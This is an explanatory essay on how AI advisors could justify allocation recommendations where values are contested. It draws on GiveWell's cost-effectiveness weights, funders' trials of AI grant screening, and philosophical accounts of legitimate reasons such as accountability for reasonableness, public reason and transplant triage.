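# How AI advisors should justify resource allocation choices that have no verifiable best answer

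## The problem of advising on allocation when no answer can be checked

Resource allocation means dividing a limited supply of money, care or time among competing uses. Foundations allocate resources when they award grants, hospitals when they decide whom to treat first, and governments when they split a budget. They have long taken advice from staff, committees and outside experts, and some now also take it from AI advisors. An AI advisor is an AI system, today usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT, that recommends a choice but leaves the decision to a person or institution.

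Many questions that people ask AI systems have verifiable answers, which someone can check against a fact, a proof or a later outcome. For example, a programmer can run a program to see whether it crashes. Questions about allocating resources seldom have verifiable answers, because they depend partly on values about which informed and reasonable people disagree, such as how much a child's life should count against higher incomes for a village. An advisor can give reasons for its recommendation, and they often sound good, but nobody has a correct answer to check them against.

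### A choice among three programmes

Suppose a foundation can spend a fixed sum on medicine that protects children from malaria, treatment for clubfoot (a condition present from birth that twists the feet inward and causes pain and loss of mobility), or cash transfers to very poor households. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, compares these options in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025). It roughly estimates that $10,000 might prevent the deaths of two children from malaria, correct clubfoot in eight children, or double the consumption of around 15 very poor people for one year.

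Those three figures are the factual part of the problem. The first depends on how many children die of malaria in a given place, how much the medicine lowers that number, what share of children would have received it anyway, and how much delivery costs. Researchers may be badly wrong about any of these, but better data would show the error.

The value part is how much three outcomes are worth relative to each other. Let *d* be the value of averting one child's death, *c* the value of correcting one case of clubfoot, and *y* the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The $10,000 then buys 2*d*, 8*c* or 15*y*. The malaria option beats the clubfoot option if 2*d* is greater than 8*c*, meaning that averting one death is worth more than correcting four cases of clubfoot. It beats cash if *d* is greater than 7.5*y*. The numbers 4 and 7.5 are break-even values, the points at which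 two options tie and the recommendation switches from one to the other.

Even if the foundation knew exactly how many child deaths the medicine would prevent and how every treated foot would fare over a lifetime, the totals would still be 2*d*, 8*c* and 15*y*, and it could not rank them until it had settled on *d*, *c* and *y*. The foundation could survey people about what they think those values are, which would be useful, but it would then have to decide whose opinions count and for how much. GiveWell has paid for such surveys and writes that more work "won't resolve what are ultimately ethical judgments".

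Some of these comparisons are much more open than others. GiveWell values averting a death at about a hundred income doublings, so a donor could cut that weight by 90% and still prefer malaria programs to cash. Malaria and clubfoot programs, however, tie exactly on the figures above if we use the weight GiveWell (2023) gave when explaining a $5.2 million grant to MiracleFeet, a clubfoot charity. It valued averting a lifetime of clubfoot at a quarter of averting a child's death.

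The estimate for the same grant depended on both facts and values. GiveWell's best guess was that the programme did 8 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. This was a little under the 10 times it normally requires, but it made the grant partly for what it would learn. Varying the treatment's long-term success rate from 25% to 75% moved the estimate from 4 to 12 times cash. Varying the weight given to a lifetime of clubfoot across a similarly plausible range moved it between 4 and 11. GiveWell did not expect data from the grant to settle either number. A long enough study of treated children could settle the success rate, but no study could settle the weight. Even so, the weight depends on how disabling clubfoot is and for how long, which are at least partly matters of fact.

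### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how and why a recommendation came about, while a justification is an account of why it is right or acceptable, whatever process produced it. People often call both "reasons", which makes them easy to confuse. If a trustee votes for the malaria programme because her brother died of the disease, mentioning him explains her vote. To justify it to the other trustees, she needs an argument that would also hold for someone who had not lost a brother to malaria.

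AI systems can give an explanation without a justification. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses three text-classifying models to screen proposals for biomedical research grants before specialists review them. Each model has learned from the texts and review scores of past proposals, and the system flags a new proposal for removal only if all three models place it in the lowest class. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals in the 2023 round. Two human reviewers read every flagged proposal and restored it if either had a reasonable doubt about removing it. They removed 63 and restored 35.

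The team also built charts that show which sections of a proposal raised or lowered its score. The charts explain why a proposal was flagged but don't justify rejecting it, because, as the team told its reviewers, the models have no evaluation criteria and rely only on statistical similarity to earlier proposals. They may flag a project simply because it is unlike anything the foundation has funded before. Reviewers are supposed to catch such cases, but they can miss them too. In a trial the year before, which ran alongside the ordinary process without affecting it, the reviewers agreed to discard one flagged proposal that the ordinary process later funded.

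People can also accept a tool's decision but reject its reasons. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, reports an audit of its own screening tool. Staff agreed with 70 of the 80 pass-or-fail decisions they audited. But in 53% of the cases where both staff and the tool had failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They rated its longer written rationales more favorably, judging 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

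When values are contested, an advisor can also give plausible justifications for opposite recommendations, and better tools would not remove this difficulty. Each of the three programmes above can be defended. A supporter of the malaria programme can argue that two children will live who would otherwise have died, and that saving a life matters more than correcting a foot. A supporter of clubfoot treatment can argue that eight children will walk without pain for decades, and that all of them certainly have the condition, whereas most children who take malaria medicine would have survived without it. A supporter of cash can argue that households know their own needs better than any foundation does, and that the other two programmes decide for them.

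A language model can write all three arguments in a few seconds. None of them needs to misstate a fact or commit a fallacy, because each is a sound argument from a value that reasonable people hold. A patient reader can find the mistake in a proof of a false theorem, but may find nothing wrong with any of these arguments. Checking catches invented figures, bad arithmetic and benefits counted twice, but several sound justifications for different allocations may remain.

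### AI advisors in grant screening

Few funders had gone this far by 2025. *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?* (Mika, 2025) reports a survey of 529 foundations by Candid, an organisation that collects data on American non-profits. Only 1% used generative AI to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. Another 3% expected to do so in the next few years, and 19% thought they might. Research funders are experimenting as well. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), which draws on March 2026 meetings with over 40 representatives from around the world, describes many organisations as still in the pilot phase.

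Part of the pressure comes from applicants, who also use AI. The GC Gibson Charitable Trust, a British funder that typically makes around ten grants a year through its online process, closed that process early in 2025 after receiving more than 600 applications, and has since stopped taking online applications. Civil Society's *Funder closes online applications and says AI has ‘ruined the process’* (2026) reports that the trust blamed AI for making it too easy to find the fund and write a submission.

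The Clothworkers' Foundation, another British grantmaker, has responded to rising demand by using AI to help assess applications. Its Open Grants Programme pays for buildings and equipment at small and medium-sized charities that work with disadvantaged people. By October 2026 it had received 1,430 eligible applications that year, and two members of staff assessed each one. Civil Society's *Grantmaking foundation announces trial usage of AI in assessment process* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the foundation began testing a system called Plinth AI for initial eligibility checks and for scoring applications against the foundation's impact framework. Staff ran the system on previous applications and compared its judgements with their own. The foundation said it was "confident enough in the results" to proceed, and that Plinth AI would soon replace one of the two assessors on each eligible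 application. Staff have the final say where the system and the human assessor disagree, and the system has no authority to reject an application.

The foundation hopes to give staff more time to assess applications, talk to applicants and make the final funding decisions. It wants to know what the technology can and cannot do before a strategy review in 2027. It has acknowledged worries about bias, data security and applicants' trust, and says it will keep comparing the system's assessments with those of staff. Sarah Covington, a freelance grants assessor outside the foundation, fears that the system may favour applications written with AI, at the expense of small charities that cannot afford the tools.

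These precautions are sensible, but comparing the system's scores with those of staff tests only whether they are consistent, not whether they are right. The foundation's *Important Notice* (2025) states that it prioritises applications by its impact framework, and those priorities are value judgments. For instance, Homeless Link's *Capital funding available via Clothworkers Foundation* tells charities that the programme favours organisations led by people with lived experience of the problems they address. Another funder could reasonably prefer the organisations that reach the most people. A system that scores exactly as the staff do reproduces the foundation's values as well as its reading of the evidence. When the two assessors disagree about whether a new kitchen at one charity should rank above a lift at another, the member of staff who decides between them has no outside fact to show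 which ranking is right.

Stanford Impact Labs, a funder of social research at Stanford University, faced the same limit and openly acknowledged it. Each year it narrows more than 70 letters of interest to a shortlist of about 15. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI agents review the literature behind each proposal, then compare proposals in pairs over a thousand times, giving a written reason for each choice. A chess rating method turns the results into a ranking. The exercise took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

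Stanford Impact Labs concedes that there is "no objective benchmark" for the right shortlist, so it compared the AI's rankings with its own past funding decisions. Across more than 200 applications from four years, the AI identified the proposals that were eventually funded about as well as the human generalist reviewers had. This is encouraging, but the test favours the reviewers. Under the usual process, a proposal had to get past them to be funded, so the AI could get no credit for picking an excellent proposal that they had wrongly rejected. The AI also shortlisted somewhat different projects, and the funder admits that it is very hard to tell whether those differences reflect bias or improvement.

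In a harsher example from 2025, officials of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to search National Endowment for the Humanities grants for any connection to diversity, equity and inclusion. The grants terminated as a result were worth over $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. A federal judge ruled the terminations unlawful in May 2026. According to the ruling, as quoted by Techdirt (2026), the officials ran a yes-or-no prompt on abbreviated project descriptions, and ChatGPT's rationales were pasted into the spreadsheets used to identify grants for termination. The prompt covered only whether a project related to diversity, which is close to a question of fact, and not the value question of whether it should lose its funding for that reason. ChatGPT's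 rationales could therefore at best support the label, and the officials had decided for themselves what would follow from it.

### Four views of a good justification

What, then, should an AI advisor offer in support of a recommendation that nobody can check? There are four main views.

1. The advisor should show its calculation, including the value weights in it, so that others can check the sums and change the weights.
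2. The advisor should give reasons that the people who lose out could accept.
3. The advisor should show how the answer depends on values, in the form "if you value this more than that, choose A; otherwise choose B", and leave the choice to people.
4. Institutions should rely on tests of the advisor and on sound procedures around it, and not on its explanations.

Their defenders have several disagreements that evidence or argument could at least narrow. Those who want the value weights on display have to ask whether one set of weights is more defensible than another. For those who want the advisor to give reasons, the question is whether a written justification improves readers' judgement or only wins their agreement. It is also unclear how much the public's own preferences should count, and whether an advisor has gone wrong if it recommends what most people would not have chosen.

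Another concern is faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason actually produced the recommendation. An unfaithful reason may still be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to what the advisor will recommend next time. Developers also need a way to grade justifications when the recommendation has no correct answer. If they train models on those grades, they need to know whether the models learn to justify their advice better or just to sound as if they do.

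## First view: show the calculation and the value weights in it

Anyone who splits a limited budget between saving lives and raising incomes gives the two a relative value, whether or not they write it down. If the foundation in the example above chooses cash transfers over malaria medicine, it acts as if averting a child's death were worth no more than 7.5 income doublings. The trustees may never have discussed that number and might strongly disagree with it. IDinsight, a research organisation that surveys people in poor countries for GiveWell, writes in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* that all donors and policymakers with limited resources are "already assigning values to these outcomes", though not explicitly.

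Supporters of the first view conclude that an AI advisor should state its value weights as numbers and show how it calculates a recommendation from them. Readers may still reject the weights, but they can see what they are. This matters especially for a language model, which can produce a fluent argument for any of the three programmes. If it has to state how many income doublings are worth as much as preventing one child's death, readers will notice if it uses one figure to justify malaria medicine and another to justify cash.

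The same number also has to apply to the next decision. If a funder pays $20,000 to avert a child's death through one programme but turns down another that would avert one for $5,000, it could save more children with the same money. Readers couldn't discover this from even well-written memos on the two programmes if the memos left out the prices.

### From outcomes to units of value

A cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good a programme does per unit of money. The analyst first estimates how many outcomes of each kind the money would buy. For malaria medicine, the analyst multiplies the number of additional children who get it by their risk of dying of malaria and by the share of those deaths that the medicine prevents. The analyst then multiplies the number of each outcome by its value weight, which GiveWell calls a moral weight, adds up the results and divides by the cost.

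GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year and measures everything else against that. Preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability counts for 2.3. The value of preventing a death rises from 84 for a newborn to a peak of 134 for children aged five to nine, then falls to 12 for people over 80. Some reasonable people reject all of these numbers, and GiveWell itself is dissatisfied with how it arrived at them.

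GiveWell last updated the list in July 2025, and its analyses from 2026 use the same unit, but its weights vary with the type of programme. According to a footnote in *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026), GiveWell counts saving a life as about 50 income doublings, instead of the usual 100, when it assesses programmes meant mainly to raise incomes. An advisor that uses GiveWell's weights therefore has to say which ones.

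To show how the weights work, GiveWell compares two hypothetical grants, leaving out side benefits such as higher earnings later in life. One grant averts the deaths of 100 children at an average age of about one. The other corrects 100 cases of clubfoot in both feet, with benefits that last 50 years. Valuing the clubfoot grant also requires a severity rating for the condition, from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation publishes such ratings for many conditions.

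| | Malaria medicine | Clubfoot treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 100 deaths averted | 100 cases corrected |
| Severity rating | not needed | 0.237 |
| Years of benefit | not needed | 50 |
| Value weight | 127 per death at age one | 2.3 per full year of healthy life |
| Total units of value | 12,700 | about 2,725 |

If the two grants cost the same, the malaria grant does about 4.7 times as much good.

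Some of the factual inputs are judgements too. The institute publishes no rating for clubfoot, so GiveWell's researchers considered milder and more severe conditions that do have ratings, and had to choose one as a stand-in (GiveWell, 2023). An advisor that reported 0.237 without explaining this choice would present a judgement as if it were a measurement.

### Break-even values

A reader who thinks 2.3 is far too low a weight for a year of disability can check whether a higher weight would change the recommendation by replacing 2.3 with an unknown, *w*. The clubfoot grant is then worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × *w*, or 1,185*w*. It ties with the malaria grant when 1,185*w* = 12,700, so *w* would have to be about 10.7, between four and five times GiveWell's weight.

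At a weight of 10.7, preventing the loss of about 12 healthy years to disability is worth as much as preventing the death of a one-year-old. At a weight of 2.3, it takes about 55 healthy years. A reader who is sure that 12 is too few can accept the recommendation without deciding on the exact number.

For the options to break even, the severity rating would have to rise from 0.237 to about 1.1, which is above the top of the scale, or the benefits would have to last 233 years. So at these weights and equal costs, no discovery about the severity of clubfoot or how long the benefits last could reverse the ranking on its own.

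A change in costs could easily reverse the ranking. By GiveWell's rough figures for a $10,000 donation, averting a death costs four times as much as correcting a case of clubfoot. With the weights in the table, the $10,000 buys about 254 units of value through malaria medicine and 218 through clubfoot treatment. The break-even weight for a year of disability drops from 10.7 to about 2.7, so a donor who thinks GiveWell slightly undervalues relief from disability should choose clubfoot treatment. Depending on the costs they use, two advisors could both do the arithmetic correctly, with one reporting that malaria medicine is nearly five times as valuable and the other that the two options almost tie.

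### Funding bars

Large funders seldom compare two programmes directly. They set a funding bar, a minimum amount of good per dollar, and look for programmes that clear it. GiveWell expresses its bar as a multiple of a benchmark, which is the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, counting only what they can then consume. GiveWell (2026) puts the benchmark at about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or one unit for roughly every $300, and reports that its bar has been 6 times the benchmark since May 2026. Ignoring other benefits, a programme that clears this bar can spend at most about $7,000 to avert the death of a five-year-old.

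GiveWell's funding bar changes with the money available. It was 10 times the benchmark in early 2023 and 8 times in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2025). It has since fallen to 6, in a year when GiveWell expects to grant over $1 billion, more than double its 2025 total. The clubfoot programme described earlier, which GiveWell estimated at 8 times cash, fell short in 2023 but would pass today with the same estimate. GiveWell calculated in 2023 that treatment would have to cost less than about $370 per child to reach the bar, but it expected to pay about $530. An advisor that reports only that a programme "does not meet the bar" omits the bar's current value, which may change within months.

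Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses other units. In July 2026 it lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) defines 1,000x to mean that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, it means saving a year of healthy life for $100.

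A value weight connects the two halves of that definition. Coefficient Giving measures the benefit of money by the natural logarithm of income, so doubling a person's income counts the same whether they are rich or poor, and an extra dollar for someone earning $50,000 adds about 1/50,000 of a unit. In an earlier update to its framework, Open Philanthropy valued a year of healthy life at two of these units, which is $100,000 at that income. Spending $100 to gain a year of healthy life is therefore 1,000x.

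The same arithmetic shows where the two funders disagree about values. Doubling someone's income adds 0.69 logarithmic units, so the two units Coefficient Giving assigns to a healthy year equal about 2.9 doublings. GiveWell values a healthy year at 2.3 doublings, so Coefficient Giving gives health about 25% more weight relative to income. After adjusting for this and for how differently the two organisations interpret evidence, Coefficient Giving estimates that its new bar corresponds to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark.

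### What a reader needs to rerun the sum

GiveWell's *Family Planning Mobile Outreach* (2026) illustrates how much an advisor would have to show. The programmes it analyses send small teams of nurses and other trained providers to communities with little access to contraception. In the Nigerian example, the charity spends $6.74 to provide a couple with a year of contraception. GiveWell estimates that half of those years would not have happened without the programme, so each additional year costs $13.48. It values an additional year at 0.86 units of value, mostly for better health and wellbeing, so each dollar produces about 0.064 units, or 19 times the benchmark. GiveWell then deducts 15% for downsides such as contraception that women did not really want, and 6% and 10% for effects on what other funders spend. This leaves about 14 times the benchmark, well above its bar for funding.

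Anyone can check this calculation on a phone, but dividing 0.064 by the published benchmark of 0.003 gives about 21, not 19. The result is 19 only if the benchmark is closer to 0.0033, so an advisor should show as many digits as it uses.

The next step is a sensitivity analysis, which means varying one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. For each important input, GiveWell publishes a range that its researchers think has a 50% chance of containing the true value.

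| Input | Best guess | Range | Result, as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's cost per year of contraception | $6.74 | $4 to $9 | 10 to 23 |
| Share of years that are additional | 50% | 25% to 70% | 7 to 19 |
| Value of an additional year | 0.86 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 5 to 22 |

Only the range for the value of an additional year takes the result below the bar of 6, and the break-even value is a little under 0.4. A donor who thinks a year of wanted contraception is worth less than that should turn the programme down. But the 0.86 mixes facts and values. In that figure, GiveWell is most unsure about how many unintended pregnancies a year of contraception prevents, which better studies could settle. An advisor should separate this factual question from the rest so that readers don't mistake a gap in the research for a moral disagreement.

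To let a reader do all this, an AI advisor would have to print:

- every input, with its unit, its source and a label that marks it as a measurement, an estimate or a value weight
- the formula that combines them
- a range for each uncertain input, and the result at both ends of it
- the break-even value of any input that could change the recommendation
- anything outside the sum that influenced the recommendation, and in which direction

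GiveWell's spreadsheets come close to this. One workbook uses blue text for inputs, green for figures from other cells and black for calculations. It also has a column headed "Anyone" where readers can enter their own values in a copy. An older workbook lists each of GiveWell's value weights in its own row, with its source beside it.

Outsiders do use the access. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes how a developer of estimation software rebuilt GiveWell's model of a cash transfer charity and found an internal inconsistency that changed the result by 11%. GiveWell is now also testing AI tools to critique its models.

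The last item on the list matters because GiveWell does not recommend grants on the numbers alone. For example, it saw international donors' cuts to family planning funding as a reason to support the contraception programmes. When a consideration like this decides the recommendation, an advisor that shows only the calculation leaves out the deciding reason.

### False precision

Critics object that a figure like "14 times the benchmark" is a chain of guesses presented as a measurement, and good evidence supports them. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell compared their estimates for a sample of each other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but their estimates for Coefficient Giving's grants, which include riskier bets on research and policy, differed by a factor of about three. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes the "fudge factor"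 of 1.6 that Coefficient Giving now uses to convert between the two sets of estimates. GiveWell also reviewed one of its past grants and found that it had done twice as much good per dollar as expected. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), researcher Alex Cohen called the estimates that GiveWell relies on when it makes a grant "pretty noisy". With errors this large, the difference between 8 and 10 times the benchmark means little.

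The errors also don't cancel out when a funder picks the programmes with the highest estimates. If a hundred programmes are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount, the funder will pick programmes that happened to be overestimated. This is known as the optimizer's curse, and it favours programmes with weak evidence, because their estimates can be furthest off.

Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for its critics, proposed that GiveWell give every input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and recalculates the result. He suggested then judging each programme by a figure near the bottom of the results, such as the 20th percentile.

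GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* accepts the ranges and some of the simulations but rejects the low-end rule. GiveWell argues that it already discounts doubtful evidence before using it in the calculation. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult incomes by 10%, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. Judging the programme by a low percentile as well would penalise it twice for the same doubt. GiveWell concedes that it cannot prove its discounts bring its estimates closer to the truth, because nobody observes the true effects.

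Supporters of explicit numbers argue that removing the number doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A funder who calls bed nets "highly cost-effective" and clubfoot treatment "promising" relies on the same shaky evidence and gives readers less to check. With ranges, readers can also see when the imprecision matters. GiveWell's illustrative estimate was that a bed net campaign in Uganda would be 18 times as cost-effective as giving cash, with a range from 7 to 27. That is very imprecise, but the whole range lies above today's funding bar. The range for the clubfoot grant extended from below the bar to above it, so the uncertainty could change the decision.

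This reply is weaker when the advisor is a language model. GiveWell's ranges are also subjective, but they come from named researchers who have studied the programme and whose past estimates others can compare with results. A model can produce a plausible range for any input without evidence to support it. Readers would need to see where each range came from and a record of how often the model's earlier ranges contained the true value.

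### What is hard to count

Ranges do not help with anything the calculation leaves out. Contraception gives women more control over their lives, but GiveWell counts this only where it improves health, income or wellbeing. GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that it may be missing the intrinsic value of control over one's own body. It also gives no value, positive or negative, to the lives that would have begun without contraception. If it valued them at even 20% of an existing life, family planning programmes would do more harm than good in its model.

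That zero is a value weight too, and it matters more than most of the weights in the spreadsheet. It is also the easiest to miss, because a sum doesn't show which terms were left out. Supporters of the first view can answer that GiveWell published the zero, explained it and reported how using 20% instead would change the result. An AI advisor could do the same, but only for omissions that it or its developers had thought of.

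Dignity is harder to capture with a weight, because some people think it wrong to value a child's life in terms of income at all. When IDinsight repeated its survey in Kenya in 2025, about a quarter of respondents said that no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to give up saving one more child. No finite weight can express that position, because enough cash transfers would eventually outweigh a death whether it counted for 134 or 134,000. An advisor could represent the position only as a rule, such as "save lives first", and would then not use the weights to choose between lives and income.

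GiveWell responds to the charge of callousness by saying that there is not enough money to prevent every preventable death, so someone has to choose. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* goes further, arguing that explicit weights can themselves respect people's dignity when they draw on the views of those the money is meant to help, instead of leaving the matter to staff. This is a good reason to ask people in poverty what they value. It is a weaker answer to the respondents who rejected the trade itself, since a formula will keep making that trade on their behalf.

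Another problem is fairness, because a total in units of value doesn't show who receives the benefits. GiveWell estimated that MiracleFeet's cost per child treated ranged from around $350 in the cheapest country to $3,800 in the most expensive. If a funder ranks countries by good done per dollar, children in the cheapest country come first, though a child in the most expensive one has the same condition and needs treatment just as much. The funder could reserve some money for every country, and the calculation would show that the money used to treat one child in the most expensive country could have treated almost eleven in the cheapest.

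The parents of an untreated child could check every figure in the calculation, find no mistake, and still ask why their child should lose out for being born where treatment is expensive. A board that has to weigh fairness against the number of children treated would want to know about this objection.

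## Second view: give reasons that those who lose out could accept

Supporters of the second view think that an advisor has justified its recommendation only if it can give the people who lose out relevant reasons they could accept, and a way to contest those reasons. The parents of the untreated child may not see a larger total benefit to other people's children as a reason at all. Because values differ, people who lose out may never agree with the decision, but they can still expect the advisor to give them more than a score.

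Suppose the foundation chooses malaria medicine and has to write to the clubfoot charity. If it writes only that its model ranked malaria higher, it reports a result but gives no reason. It would do better to explain that the money could avert two deaths or correct eight cases of clubfoot, that it gives priority to preventing a child's death, and that it would reconsider if the charity's costs fell. The charity may still disagree, but it can see that the foundation considered its patients, and it knows what evidence might change the decision.

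Whether people could accept a reason is a different question from whether they do. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish power that is legitimate from power that the public believes to be legitimate, and point out that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Similarly, applicants may stop complaining after getting a bad reason or stay angry after getting a good one. Losing out also isn't enough to make a reason unacceptable, since any other choice would have disappointed someone else.

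### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known version of this view in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). They were writing about American health insurers, which had to decide which new treatments to cover. Patients had little reason to trust companies that saved money by refusing coverage. Daniels and Sabin doubted that people would ever agree on principles precise enough to settle such cases, so they asked what would make a refusal legitimate without that agreement. They proposed four conditions, which together they called accountability for reasonableness.

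The publicity condition requires an insurer to make its decisions and reasons accessible to everyone, including people the decisions do not affect. Daniels and Sabin compare the resulting record to case law. An insurer that has published its reason for covering one treatment must apply the same reason to the next similar treatment or explain the difference. When a language model writes a new argument for each case, there is no similar pressure to be consistent unless someone keeps the earlier arguments and compares them.

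Under the relevance condition, a reason counts only if fair-minded people can agree that it is relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. For example, an insurer may refuse a treatment because it does not work, or because the same money would help other members much more. It could not expect a patient to accept pleasing shareholders as a reason. "Fair-minded" means willing to look for terms that everyone can justify to each other, so a person who rejects every reason that goes against them does not get a veto.

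The appeals condition lets patients and doctors challenge a decision, and requires the insurer to revise it if new evidence or arguments justify doing so. Patients may know something about their own case that the people who wrote the rule never considered. Finally, the enforcement condition requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that insurers meet the other three conditions.

Only the relevance condition is about the content of the reasons. An AI advisor can draft reasons that meet it, but the other conditions require the institution to publish those reasons, hear appeals and submit to regulation.

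### Public reason

The relevance condition resembles an idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked why intelligent people who argue honestly from the same evidence still disagree, and attributed their disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People give different weight to the same considerations, partly because they have led different lives. Concepts such as need are vague in borderline cases, and there may be strong moral considerations on both sides. A nurse who has watched children die of malaria and a surgeon who has corrected hundreds of feet could disagree about the foundation's grant for all of these reasons, without either being selfish or confused.

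Rawls concluded that citizens should settle basic political questions using public reason, which means offering considerations that they sincerely believe other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. They should not settle these questions by appealing to a religion or a complete moral theory that others may reasonably reject. An advisor following this standard could not argue that God wants children saved first, but it might be able to argue that a child who dies loses every other opportunity. It could also mention how many people each programme helps, but it could not justify its choice by the secular theory that total welfare is all that matters.

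Rawls meant public reason to apply to constitutional questions and basic justice, and did not require it for every budget. Supporters of the second view extend his idea when they apply it to decisions about who gets a grant or a hospital bed.

### Why a good argument may not be enough

An acceptable reason may have nothing to do with how a decision was made. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) distinguishes between explanations, mere justifications and justifying explanations. A mere justification tells people only why a decision was permissible, while a justifying explanation also tells them how and why it came about.

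Suppose the trustees turn down the clubfoot charity because they dislike its director, and then have a language model write a sound argument for malaria medicine. The argument they give the charity is a mere justification. It would be a justifying explanation if it were the reason they chose malaria medicine.

Lazar argues that a mere justification, which shows only that power was used for good ends, cannot make that power legitimate. When some people control what happens to others, who have no such control in return, they threaten those people's freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together, even if they use the power well. They must therefore pursue the right ends, in the right way, and have the right to decide. As Lazar points out, people have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator simply because he is a dictator.

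To judge whether decision-makers have met the other two standards, people need to know which rules they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them. Lazar concludes that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are governing legitimately. They need not describe every calculation inside a model. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system that estimated people's incomes by averaging sent thousands of them notices to repay welfare benefits. Knowing that rule was enough to see that the government had no right to use it.

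Lazar does not require every explanation to justify the decision, because people may need an explanation most when a decision was wrong. Lazar accepts that perhaps officials should meet Rawls's test by acting only on reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, but thinks it probably matters more that their reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them.

This argument is about governing, and a small foundation that gives away its own money hardly governs anyone. The argument applies more clearly to public bodies, and it is stronger when many institutions rely on the same system. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Stone and Mittelstadt add that outside suppliers like this make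 real policy choices without having gone through any process that gives them the right to do so. A company that scored applications for a hundred foundations would be in a similar position.

### Two patients and one liver

Medical triage is a hard test of this view because the person who loses out may die. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed eight main principles for such decisions and sorted them into four kinds.

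Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients, neither of whom will survive until another liver becomes available. Patient A is 61, has waited eight months and will die within days without a transplant. With one, A could expect to live another eight years. Patient B is 29, joined the list last month and will die within several weeks without a transplant, but could expect to live another 30 years with one.

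| Kind of principle | Principle | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | A or B, with equal chances |
| Treat people equally | First come, first served | A |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first | A |
| Favour the worst off | Youngest first | B |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives | A tie |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most years of life | B |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Favour people who will save others, such as nurses in an epidemic | A tie, on these facts |
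| Promote or reward usefulness | Favour people who have served others, such as past organ donors | A tie, on these facts |

Even people who agree to favour the worst off can disagree about this case, because "worst off" could mean closest to death, which would be A, or having lived the fewest years, which would be B.

Persad and his colleagues found that no single principle was enough. They rejected first come, first served because it favours people with the money and connections to get on a list early. They also rejected sickest first when shortages last, because it ignores how patients will do after treatment. Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines youngest first, prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries, and in public health emergencies also favours people who can save others. It adjusts youngest first so that adolescents and young adults come before infants. Under this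 system, B would get the liver.

A hospital could justify choosing B by telling A that B has had 32 fewer years of life, and that the same rule would have favoured A at 29. Persad and his colleagues argue that this rule differs from discrimination by race or sex because everyone passes through each age. A might well reply that a patient with days to live has the most urgent claim. American transplant rules do rank liver patients mainly by medical urgency, and B could accept urgency as a relevant reason too. But neither patient could accept being passed over because the other had donated to the hospital's building fund.

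### How NICE gives reasons

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises treatments for the National Health Service in England and has to say publicly when it refuses patients a treatment. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. If a new drug costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment and adds two QALYs, the extra cost is £30,000 per QALY. For about two decades, NICE generally compared this figure with a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025, the British government announced that the threshold would rise to £25,000 to £35,000, alongside a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs.

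Some of NICE's value weights reflect arguments about who deserves priority. Since 2022 it has been able to multiply the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. At the higher weight, a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY counts as if it cost about £29,400. NICE might refuse a cheaper drug to a patient with a milder condition, but it can point to a published reason that applies to everyone.

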